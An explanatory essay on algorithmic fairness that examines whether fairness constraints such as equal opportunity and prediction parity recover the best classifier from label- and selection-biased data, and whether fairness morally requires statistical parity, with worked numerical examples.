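Favier and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data that satisfied label parity but not necessarily parity given the features. They generated each person's group and label independently, then used both to generate each feature separately. They added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, trained every method on the biased data, evaluated it on the original data, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

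| Method | How it works | Under label bias | Under selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Penalizes a model if a second model can infer group from its predictions | Small parity gap and the best overall performance | Disadvantaged one group and lost accuracy |
| Learning fair representations | Recodes the features to hide group membership | Similar pattern, but less pronounced, with poor performance | Similar pattern, but less pronounced, with poor performance |
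| Disparate impact remover | Adjusts each feature separately to make the groups more alike | Little affected by increasing bias | Little affected by increasing bias |
| Reweighing | Weights people by group and label | Poor, as expected | Worse than expected |

The results for adversarial debiasing fit the theory, since the method pushes predictions towards parity on the biased data. The disparate impact remover's stability is less informative. Favier and colleagues suspect that the artificial data suited it, because they generated the features independently of one another given group and label, and the remover also treats each feature separately.

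Reweighing should have done well under selection bias, and Favier and colleagues say they have no sound theoretical explanation for why it didn't. They suggest that the classifier they used, a random forest, may respond less to weights than other models. This is plausible, because if the forest's decision trees keep splitting the data until each final set contains only one label, weights can't change a tree's answer for that set. Repeating the experiment with logistic regression, which uses the weights directly, would be a simple check.

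Wick and colleagues did use logistic regression, and reweighing still overcompensated. But their selection experiment also included 20% label bias, so it doesn't show how reweighing handles selection bias alone. For now, the claim that reweighing reverses selection rests more on the algebra than on either experiment.

### Equal opportunity and the best classifier

A decision maker may be able to correct yes/no decisions without knowing everyone's exact chance of a positive label. Both kinds of bias usually preserve the order of people within a group, so a person with a higher original chance than another member also has a higher recorded chance. The decision maker then only needs to choose the right threshold for each group.

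Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask which fairness constraints lead training to the right thresholds. In their model, the best classifier selects the same share p of each group. A person's original label differs from that classifier's prediction with the same probability η, called the noise, for everyone. Both groups therefore have a base rate of p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η. The best classifier may use different rules in the two groups, so training on Group 1 alone isn't enough.

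Group 1's data are accurate, but Group 2's are biased. Some of Group 2's members are missing, at rates that depend on their label, and some of the remaining positives are recorded as negatives. The trained classifier is the one that makes the fewest errors on the biased data among those that satisfy a constraint.

The earlier example fits this model, with p = 50% and η = 20%. The best classifier selects everyone with an 80% chance. If half of Group 2's positives are missing, ordinary training still finds this classifier, because 67% of the remaining people it should select have positive records. If four fifths are missing, only 80 positives remain among those people, along with 100 negatives. Ordinary training then produces a classifier that rejects everyone in Group 2, because this makes 100 errors on the remaining records, while the best classifier makes 120.

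Equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, prevents this. A classifier that rejects everyone in Group 2 has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would have to reject everyone in Group 1 as well. That would raise its errors in Group 1 from 200 to 500 per 1,000 people while avoiding only 20 in Group 2.

The best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data because the bias removes positives without regard to their features. It originally selected 400 of Group 2's 500 positives and now selects 80 of the 100 that remain, so the rate is still 80%, the same as in Group 1. Recording some positives as negative at random wouldn't change the rate either.

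With people missing from Group 2, the best classifier selects 500 of the 1,000 people in Group 1 (50%) but only 180 of the 600 left in Group 2 (30%), so a parity constraint rules it out. The most accurate classifier that satisfies parity on these records selects 50% of each group, including 120 people in Group 2 who have only a 20% chance of a positive label. Applied to the original population, it would select 64% of Group 2 and 50% of Group 1.

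Blum and Stangl give a simpler counterexample without noise. If half of each group is positive and half of Group 2's positives disappear from the data, a perfect classifier selects one half of Group 1 and one third of Group 2, so parity excludes it.

### How much bias equal opportunity can withstand

Let r be Group 2's share of the original population, β₁ and β₀ the shares of its positives and negatives that stay in the data, and ν the share of its remaining positives that get a negative record. Blum and Stangl prove in Theorem 4.1 that training under equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

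(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first inequality means that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than rejecting everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone. These two comparisons are enough because the proof shows that any other classifier satisfying the constraint can be changed, without adding errors, into a mixture of the best classifier and one of the two extremes. A mixture's error lies between the errors of its parts, so it can't be lower than the best classifier's.

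Both inequalities are easier to satisfy if Group 2 is small and the noise is low, because accurate data from Group 1 then dominate. If Group 2 makes up at most a third of the population and the noise is below 25%, equal opportunity works no matter how many people are missing or mislabelled, as long as some correct records of each kind remain.

If label bias is the only bias, the two groups are the same size, and noise is 20%, ordinary training finds the best classifier until 37.5% of Group 2's positives are recorded as negative. Training under equal opportunity finds it until 75% are, and above that the resulting classifier rejects everyone in both groups.

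Prediction parity does just as well in this case. Blum and Stangl describe it as inadequate for label bias too, but their counterexample depends on people being missing from the data. Changing labels doesn't change whom a classifier selects, so the best classifier still selects half of each group and satisfies parity. The only serious alternative is again the classifier that rejects everyone, so the limit is the same 75%.

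The table compares the methods under Blum and Stangl's assumptions. The first three rows are their results, and the last follows from the reasoning above. "Yes" means a method recovers the best classifier over some range of noise and bias.

| Method | Missing people | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting Group 2's positives to match Group 1's base rate | Yes | Yes | No |
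| Prediction parity on the biased data | No | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because it also compares false positive rates. If half of Group 2's positives are recorded as negative, the best classifier appears to have a false positive rate of 40% in Group 2, compared with 20% in Group 1, even though it classified many of those apparent false positives correctly.

### When the assumptions fail

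Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how much data is enough. They simulated a population with a 20% minority and 40% noise, deleted varying shares of the minority's positives, and trained a small logistic regression model under equalized odds. In theory, equalized odds should also work when people are missing from the data. They averaged the results over 50 runs and all levels of deletion.

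| Training examples | Agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives deleted, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of minority members. Even with 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better when no more than a fifth of the positives were missing. A constraint adds sampling error because the training procedure estimates the minority's error rates from few people, and when the bias is mild, this error can do more harm than the bias. The simulations used a high noise level, so fewer examples would probably be enough with cleaner data.

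Akpinar and colleagues also varied the majority's base rate while keeping the minority's at 50%. With 30,000 training examples, the constrained model generally did not match the best classifier when the base rates differed.

A small change to the running example shows why. Suppose only 200 of Group 2's 1,000 members have an 80% chance of being positive and the other 800 have a 20% chance. Each set contains 160 positives, so the best classifier finds half of Group 2's positives, compared with 80% of Group 1's. This classifier violates equal opportunity even without bias, so the constraint rules it out. If there were no noise, the best classifier would find every positive in both groups and satisfy equal opportunity despite unequal base rates.

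Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption in others, such as crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relax several of these assumptions. They first let the noise vary from person to person up to a limit, while still requiring equal base rates. Equal opportunity then recovers the best classifier if the same two inequalities hold with that limit in place of η.

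Theorem 9 of the same paper does not assume equal base rates. It assumes instead that the best classifier allowed to decline to answer when a person's chance of being positive is too close to 50% accepts the same share of positives in each group. This can happen with different base rates, for instance if it accepts 40 of the 50 positives per 100 people in one group and 24 of the 30 in the other. Under the same inequalities, a normal classifier trained on the biased data under equal opportunity then gives the right answer for everyone the cautious classifier would have judged.

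The theorem doesn't cover people for whom the cautious classifier declines to answer. If they make up half the population, the theorem guarantees the right decision only for the other half. It also replaces one assumption about the original population with another, that the cautious classifier had equal true positive rates. An analyst with only biased data can't check this directly.

Sharma and Deshpande also find conditions under which prediction parity recovers the best classifier from data with missing people. Their result is compatible with Blum and Stangl's counterexample because the two papers calculate parity on different populations. Sharma and Deshpande average over the original mix of features, where a perfect classifier still selects half of each group. Calculating parity this way in practice would require the features of the missing people, much as Wick and colleagues' semi-supervised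 classifier needs representative unlabelled data.

Even then, parity can require narrower conditions than equal opportunity. With equally large groups, 20% noise and no wrong labels, parity works only if more than about 6% of Group 2's positives remain in the data, while equal opportunity works however few remain.

### Restoring the rate without restoring the labels

Recovering the best classifier is different from recovering each person's original label. Favier and colleagues make this point about the health care data that used costs as a proxy for needs. Rebalancing the labels isn't enough, because changing the wrong patients' labels could make the data even less accurate.

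Suppose Group 2 again has 500 positives among 1,000 people, and an assessor wrongly records 100 randomly chosen positives as negative. Group 2's recorded base rate is then 40%, compared with 50% in Group 1. An analyst could close the gap by changing 100 of Group 2's 600 negative records to positive.

| Records changed | Correct changes | New mistakes | Wrong records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
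| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 at random | 17 | 83 | 167 |
| 100 among people with an 80% chance | 44 | 56 | 111 |
| The 100 wrong ones | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows all have a parity gap of zero, but two of them contain more wrong records than the analyst started with, even though one of those two makes the best possible use of the features. Of the 180 people with an 80% chance and a negative record, only 80 were originally positive, so most changes to these records are mistakes. Changing records reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the changed records were wrong.

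Parity can also hold in the records before anyone corrects them. Blum and Stangl describe a group in which a quarter of the people are positive, but two thirds of the negatives go missing from the data and half of the positives are recorded as negative. A group of 200 positives and 600 negatives then has 100 positive and 300 negative records. The recorded base rate is still 25%, so reweighting to match the other group changes nothing, even though half of the positives have the wrong label.

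Identifying mislabelled records requires information about individuals, such as further judgements of the same cases. Singer and colleagues study labels that combine the votes of several annotators. If enough annotators are sufficiently reliable, the combined labels approach the true labels as the number of annotators grows. The parity gap in the combined labels then approaches the gap in the true labels, whether or not that gap is zero.

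Majority voting doesn't remove a bias that the annotators share. Suppose 11 annotators independently give each member of Group 1 a positive label with probability 55%, and each member of Group 2 with probability 45%. Each annotator's labels have an expected parity gap of 10 points. The majority label will be positive for an expected 63.3% of Group 1 and 36.7% of Group 2, a gap of 26.6 points, and adding more annotators with the same bias would widen it.

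## Does fairness require parity?

A parity constraint can undo some kinds of bias if the original labels satisfied parity. If they didn't, the case for parity has to be a moral one. It then depends on whether it is unjust for groups to have different base rates, and whether decisions should be equal across groups when base rates aren't. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. For example, a hospital is right to treat more patients from a polluted district, even though the difference in illness rates should never have arisen.

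The table gives a case for each combination of answers. The football example continues the one about sports fans. The others come from *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, by Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi.

| Case | Are the unequal base rates unjust? | Should decisions be equal across groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, some of whom couldn't afford unpaid internships | Yes | Arguably yes |
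| Unborn children, some exposed to pollution | Yes | No |
| Flood victims in a city and its suburbs | No | To some extent |
| Football fans on a mailing list | No | No |

### When are unequal base rates unjust?

Hertweck and colleagues distinguish a person's potential at birth, the abilities they develop, and the record of those abilities that a decision maker sees. Circumstances can lead groups with equal potential to develop unequal abilities, which they call "life's bias", and measurement bias can give groups with equal abilities unequal records. Friedler and colleagues' single axiom covers both equal potential and equal ability, but the moral arguments in the two cases may differ.

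Suppose a bank's records show that women repay loans less often than men. Binns suggests two possible explanations. Lenders may have let men pay late without recording it, which is measurement bias, or more women may be single parents with little money to spare, which is life's bias. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the same moral principle could apply to both. A woman isn't responsible for lenders' leniency towards men or for the social arrangements that leave more women raising children alone. If it is unfair for her to be disadvantaged by the first, the same seems true of the second.

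This suggests enforcing prediction parity whenever groups start with equal potential and either kind of bias makes them unequal later. But people's abilities also reflect their own choices, so Hertweck and colleagues restrict the rule to life's bias that is unjust. What counts as unjust depends on the theory of justice. Luck egalitarians hold that all inequalities for which people aren't responsible are unjust. John Rawls accepted inequalities due to talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth doesn't influence them and that institutions work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

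Like Phillips, Hertweck and colleagues see a difficulty in explaining a gap between groups by choice, but they argue that whatever leads the groups to choose differently need not be unjust. Some philosophers think parents do no injustice by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this raises the children's measured intelligence. If the custom is more common in some cultures than others, the resulting gap wouldn't be unjust on this view, although a luck egalitarian would disagree.

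The paper's other reply concerns a genetic disease that is more common in one population. Spending more on that population's treatment is just, even though it gives the groups unequal circumstances. This example is less helpful because the extra spending reduces a gap in health, so it shows that unequal circumstances can be just, but not that unequal results can be.

### An unjust cause, but no case for equal decisions

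Hertweck and colleagues then give a counterexample to their own rule. In it, a severe disorder shortens children's lives and causes great pain. All children have the same risk at conception, but pollution during pregnancy increases it. Employers discriminate against mothers in the "green" group, so these mothers can only afford to live near chemical factories. Their children have the disorder more often than children in the "orange" group. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a perfect predictor identifies who needs it.

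Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 green children and 10 of every 1,000 orange children would have the disorder. The predictor selects exactly these children, so it violates parity. The next table shows the effects of treating both groups at the same rate, even if doctors chose the children as well as possible.

| Treated per 1,000 in each group | Green children left with the disorder | Orange children given migraines for nothing |
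|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 |

Every departure from the perfect predictor harms someone and helps nobody, so the argument doesn't depend on adding up benefits across people, as a utilitarian argument would. No child has reason to prefer a different decision, so nobody has a complaint against the unequal rates. The green families' complaint is against the employers who discriminated against them and the factories that polluted their neighbourhoods.

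One objection is that the treatment benefits only some people, whereas a job or a loan benefits almost anyone who gets it. Hertweck and colleagues answer that many familiar cases are mixed too. A student may be worse off at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner who reoffends on parole may return to prison with a longer record. That is true, but most rejected job applicants still want the job. When there are fewer jobs than applicants, an accurate decision leaves some people with a reason to prefer a different decision, so the argument from the treatment example doesn't apply. The example shows that fairness doesn't always require parity, but it doesn't settle the cases that cause most disputes.

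### A case for equal decisions without injustice

The flood example is meant to show that fairness can require parity even if no injustice caused the groups to differ. Rescuers send drones to people trapped by a flood. The orange group lives mostly in a dense city and the green group mostly in thinly populated suburbs, because people slightly prefer neighbours from their own group. A flight to the city is more likely to save someone, so a model that maximizes the number of rescues neglects the suburbs.

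Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has the same need to be rescued and nobody deserves a lower chance of rescue because they live in a suburb. They conclude that fairness favours equal chances, though rescuers should balance this against the number of lives saved. To see how much the balance matters, suppose that rescuers can make 100 flights, that 1,000 people are trapped in each area, and that a flight saves an average of five people in the city and one in the suburbs.

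| Flights to the city | Flights to the suburbs | Chance of rescue in the city | Chance of rescue in the suburbs | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 500 |
| 50 | 50 | 25% | 5% | 300 |
| 17 | 83 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 168 |

Dividing the flights equally doesn't equalize the chances of rescue, so anyone who demands parity has to say which of the two should be equal. Equalizing the chances would mean 332 more deaths. A critic could add that people who didn't know where they lived would choose to send every flight to the city, because that gives them a 25% chance of rescue instead of about 8%. Hertweck and colleagues expect a conflict between fairness and the number of lives saved, and concede that this example is less robust than the one about pollution. The example supports giving the suburbs some priority, but full parity is much harder to defend.

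### Parity as equality of opportunity

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general account of when parity is appropriate. It compares what a person gets from a decision, A, with what the person ought to get given the things they are accountable for, D. (A here is not the sensitive attribute.) The difference, U = A − D, is the person's undeserved advantage or disadvantage. The paper's version of Rawls's equality of opportunity requires people with the same D to have the same distribution of U, whatever their group.

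If a positive prediction is the benefit, A = Ŷ. If everyone also deserves the same, D is a constant. Comparing people with the same D means comparing everybody, and subtracting a constant from Ŷ doesn't affect whether its distribution is the same in each group. The requirement is therefore prediction parity. If people instead deserve what their true label indicates, D = Y, and the requirement becomes equalized odds.

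For a lender, the choice between the two criteria then depends on whether people are accountable for their ability to repay. Heidari and colleagues don't answer that question, and they warn that true labels may reflect past injustice. But this argument for parity needs the strong premise that all loan applicants deserve exactly the same chance of a loan, which few people think is true.

The account also assumes that a positive decision has the same value for everyone. Heidari and colleagues illustrate parity with an invasive medical examination that is worth 1 to a patient with the disease and −1 to a patient without it. Avoiding it has the opposite values. The example doesn't fit, because a patient's benefit depends on whether the decision is correct. A perfect predictor would give everyone the full benefit while examining more people in the group with more disease, as in the pollution case.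 *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) addresses this gap by adding the utility of predicted outcomes to Hertweck and colleagues' framework.

Another argument for parity uses John Roemer's proposal to measure effort by a person's rank within their own group. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. Alice and Bob should have the same prospects if we compare years. But if we compare ranks, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because she is first among the women and he is first among the men, and she may get a better job than Bob.

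If decisions depend only on people's rank within their group, the same share of each group gets each outcome, so parity follows without assuming that everyone deserves the same. But ranking within groups treats the entire difference between groups as due to circumstance. If half the gap in education came from unequal schools and half from choices people are responsible for, ranking would remove both halves.

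### Can decisions satisfy parity and still be unfair?

Dwork and colleagues describe three ways to satisfy parity while treating individuals unfairly:

- An organization looks for talented people among those who studied economics. In one group the most talented people go into finance, but in the other they go into engineering. The organization selects equal shares of both groups and gets the less talented members of the second.
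- A prejudiced employer deliberately picks unqualified members of a group, so that their failure seems to justify rejecting the group in future. A milder version is to interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit without looking for the best ones.
- An advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people who are likely to be interested in one group and people who aren't in the other.

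These cases show that parity isn't sufficient for fairness, but it could still be necessary. Fairness could require an employer both to satisfy parity and to choose the best candidates within each group.

The philosopher Tim Räz defends parity against this kind of criticism in *Group Fairness* (2021). He reviews the arguments of Dwork and colleagues and of Moritz Hardt and colleagues, and finds the case against parity "rather weak". Part of his reply, according to *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022), is that people can manipulate the rival criteria in the same way. He also argues that parity has a distinctive role among fairness criteria, and that decision makers have to balance it against other considerations.

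In an example adapted from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), black men, black women, white men and white women are four equally large groups of applicants, and an employer accepts every black man and every white woman but nobody else. The acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each sex, which satisfies statistical parity, yet no black woman gets a job. If all the applicants are qualified, the employer also satisfies equal opportunity for race and for sex. The paper's remedy is to check either criterion across a large number of subgroups.

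Dwork and colleagues' own principle, that similar people should get similar decisions, also has loopholes. A bank that rejects everyone satisfies it. A subtler problem appears in Dwork and colleagues' example of what happens without parity. The figures below apply their proportions to a population of 1,000.

| | Low credit score | High credit score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 90 | 10 | 100 |
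| Majority | 90 | 810 | 900 |

A lender advertises better terms to people with high scores and treats people with similar scores alike. But a hostile lender could show low scorers an offensive advertisement instead of the ordinary one, which would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority. A parity requirement would prevent this.

However, the lender can't usefully satisfy both principles. If low scorers see the better offer with probability s and high scorers with probability t, parity requires 0.9s + 0.1t = 0.1s + 0.9t, so s = t and everyone must have the same chance of seeing the better offer. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest keeping parity between the groups and requiring similar treatment only within each group. They match members of the minority to members of the majority who are as similar as possible overall, and give the minority members the treatment their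 matches would get. They note that one rationale for affirmative action is that measured similarity doesn't account for potential that people couldn't develop because of unequal access to resources.

Hardt and colleagues object that parity can also be too strong, because it excludes a perfect predictor when base rates differ (summarized in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, 2021). The objection has force if accurate decisions would be fair. In *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, Ramnarayan (2018) replies that current base rates may not be the best guide if historical mistreatment explains the difference. But he doesn't recommend enforcing parity blindly, since a classifier with too little information might achieve parity by choosing people almost arbitrarily. He would rather find out why the base rates differ and build those reasons into the fairness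 criterion.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden's coin example in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* also challenges the idea that fair prediction requires parity. Each person gets a labelled coin and a place in one of two rooms at random, and the algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose coin is labelled above 0.5.

| | Predicted heads | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
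| Room A | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Room B | 50% | 40% | 40% |

The algorithm uses the best possible evidence and ignores the rooms, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet it violates prediction parity and equalized odds, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups is not ruled out as a requirement of fairness. Even that one is controversial, since Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias.

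Hedden acknowledges that rooms aren't like races or sexes, which have histories of oppression and influence people's lives. Random assignment would almost never produce rooms this different if they contained thousands of people. When large social groups differ this much, there is usually a cause, and it may be unjust. Hedden answers that the injustice would then lie in society, or in how people use the predictions, and not in the algorithm. He also accepts that a violation of parity can be evidence of unfairness.

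His practical advice rests on an analogy with congestion charges, which reduce rush-hour traffic in cities but cost poor drivers a larger share of their income. A government could keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a court might keep an accurate risk score while the government reforms criminal justice, or the court might change the threshold at which a score leads to detention.

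The weakness of this advice is that the people who design an algorithm usually can't change the tax system, and the people who can may refuse. Hedden accepts that there may then be good reason to modify a fair algorithm because of its consequences. His argument is therefore compatible with using equal decisions to reduce social inequality, although he denies that a predictor must satisfy parity to be fair.

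### Do differences in taste wrong anybody?

If 45% of men and 15% of women follow football, a club that emails ticket offers to its fans will contact three times as many men as women. This seems to wrong nobody because, as in the pollution case, nobody has reason to want a different decision. Women who follow football get the offer, and those who don't would only delete it.

Preferences can also result from unequal opportunities. Suppose 30% of girls at schools with a girls' football team follow the sport, compared with 10% at schools without one, and the team explains the difference. The club's emails still don't wrong the girls who aren't interested. But those at schools without a team may have a complaint against their school, because it never gave them the chance to find out whether they liked the game.

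The answer changes if the club offers free coaching. With 1,000 girls at each kind of school, a club that coached every current fan would give 300 places to girls who already had a team and 100 to girls who didn't. Coaching also creates interest, so this policy would probably widen the gap. The majority in *Cohen v. Brown University* worried similarly about using women's recorded interest to limit their places in college sport. Job advertisements are more like coaching than ticket offers, because someone may not consider engineering until they see an opening.

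Not every difference in taste is suspect. People aren't responsible for their native language, but there is no injustice in French speakers buying more French newspapers. An outside influence on people's preferences makes a gap unjust only if the influence was unjust, such as a school's refusal to let girls play football. Even then, a woman who doesn't care for football has a real preference. She may be owed the opportunity to play, but nobody needs to persuade her to take it just to make the numbers equal.

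### Equal base rates as a long-term goal

Unjust base rates give governments and institutions a reason to change the conditions that produce them. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) says prediction parity is better described as an ideal, because it would arise in a world where opportunities didn't depend on group membership. But it might not arise even there if the groups' tastes still differed. Even when parity would hold in a fairer world, imposing it in this one can be a mistake. For example, without pollution or discrimination, the green and orange children would need treatment at the same rate, but treating them at the same rate now would harm some of them.

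Researchers who study decisions over time call equal base rates "qualification parity". Valdrighi and colleagues define it as equality between groups in the average label, E[Y | A = a], which is label parity when the label is yes/no. They treat it as something decisions can bring about. A bank's loans this year affect borrowers' finances and therefore who can repay later, though not who can repay this year. The bank tries to maximize its total reward over many rounds while keeping the gap in base rates below a small tolerance.

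Prediction parity is different because a bank can achieve it immediately by changing whom it approves, but this may move the groups further apart. Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points and a default lowers it by 30. Each group has 100 people, and the bank lends to 50 people in Group 1, of whom 45 repay.

| Loans in Group 2 | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score, Group 2 | Average change in score, Group 1 |
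|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (equal approval rates) | 32 | 18 | −2.2 | +3.0 |
| 30 | 26 | 4 | +1.4 | +3.0 |

Equal approval rates widen the gap by 5.2 points, while the more cautious policy widens it by 1.6. To narrow it, the bank would have to do something else, such as offer smaller loans or longer terms so that more of Group 2's borrowers repay. But equal decisions can also narrow a gap. If a training course teaches a skill to everyone it admits, admitting equal shares of two groups at random will narrow the gap in that skill.

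Earlier work by Liu and colleagues and by D'Amour and colleagues showed that fairness in each round doesn't guarantee long-term fairness. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) classifies the feedback loops through which automated decisions amplify bias over time, and finds cases where constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that learns a lending policy by trial and error, although the bank sees repayment only for the people it approves. The method encourages the bank to approve some applicants partly to learn more about people like them. In partly simulated environments, it achieved about the same fairness and performance as a method given every label. The simulations specify how people respond to decisions. A real bank would have to estimate this, and repayment depends on wages,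 rents and family responsibilities as well as on the bank's loans.

The formal version of the problem requires the gap to stay within the tolerance in every round. If the groups start with base rates of 60% and 40%, no policy can meet this requirement at first, because the earliest decisions affect only later labels. For such a population, parity makes sense only as an eventual goal.

A policy could also reach qualification parity by harming the better-off group. If Group 1's base rate fell from 60% to 40%, the gap would disappear, but nobody would have gained. Heidari and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this problem by improving the worst-off group's position as far as possible and allowing an inequality only if it benefits that group. Under that standard, rates of 65% and 55% would be better than 40% for both groups, despite the 10-point gap.

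Long-term policies may come too late for people who are already adults. Better schools won't help a 40-year-old whose school didn't teach calculus. An employer might help her by admitting more people like her to its training scheme, provided the scheme also teaches calculus.
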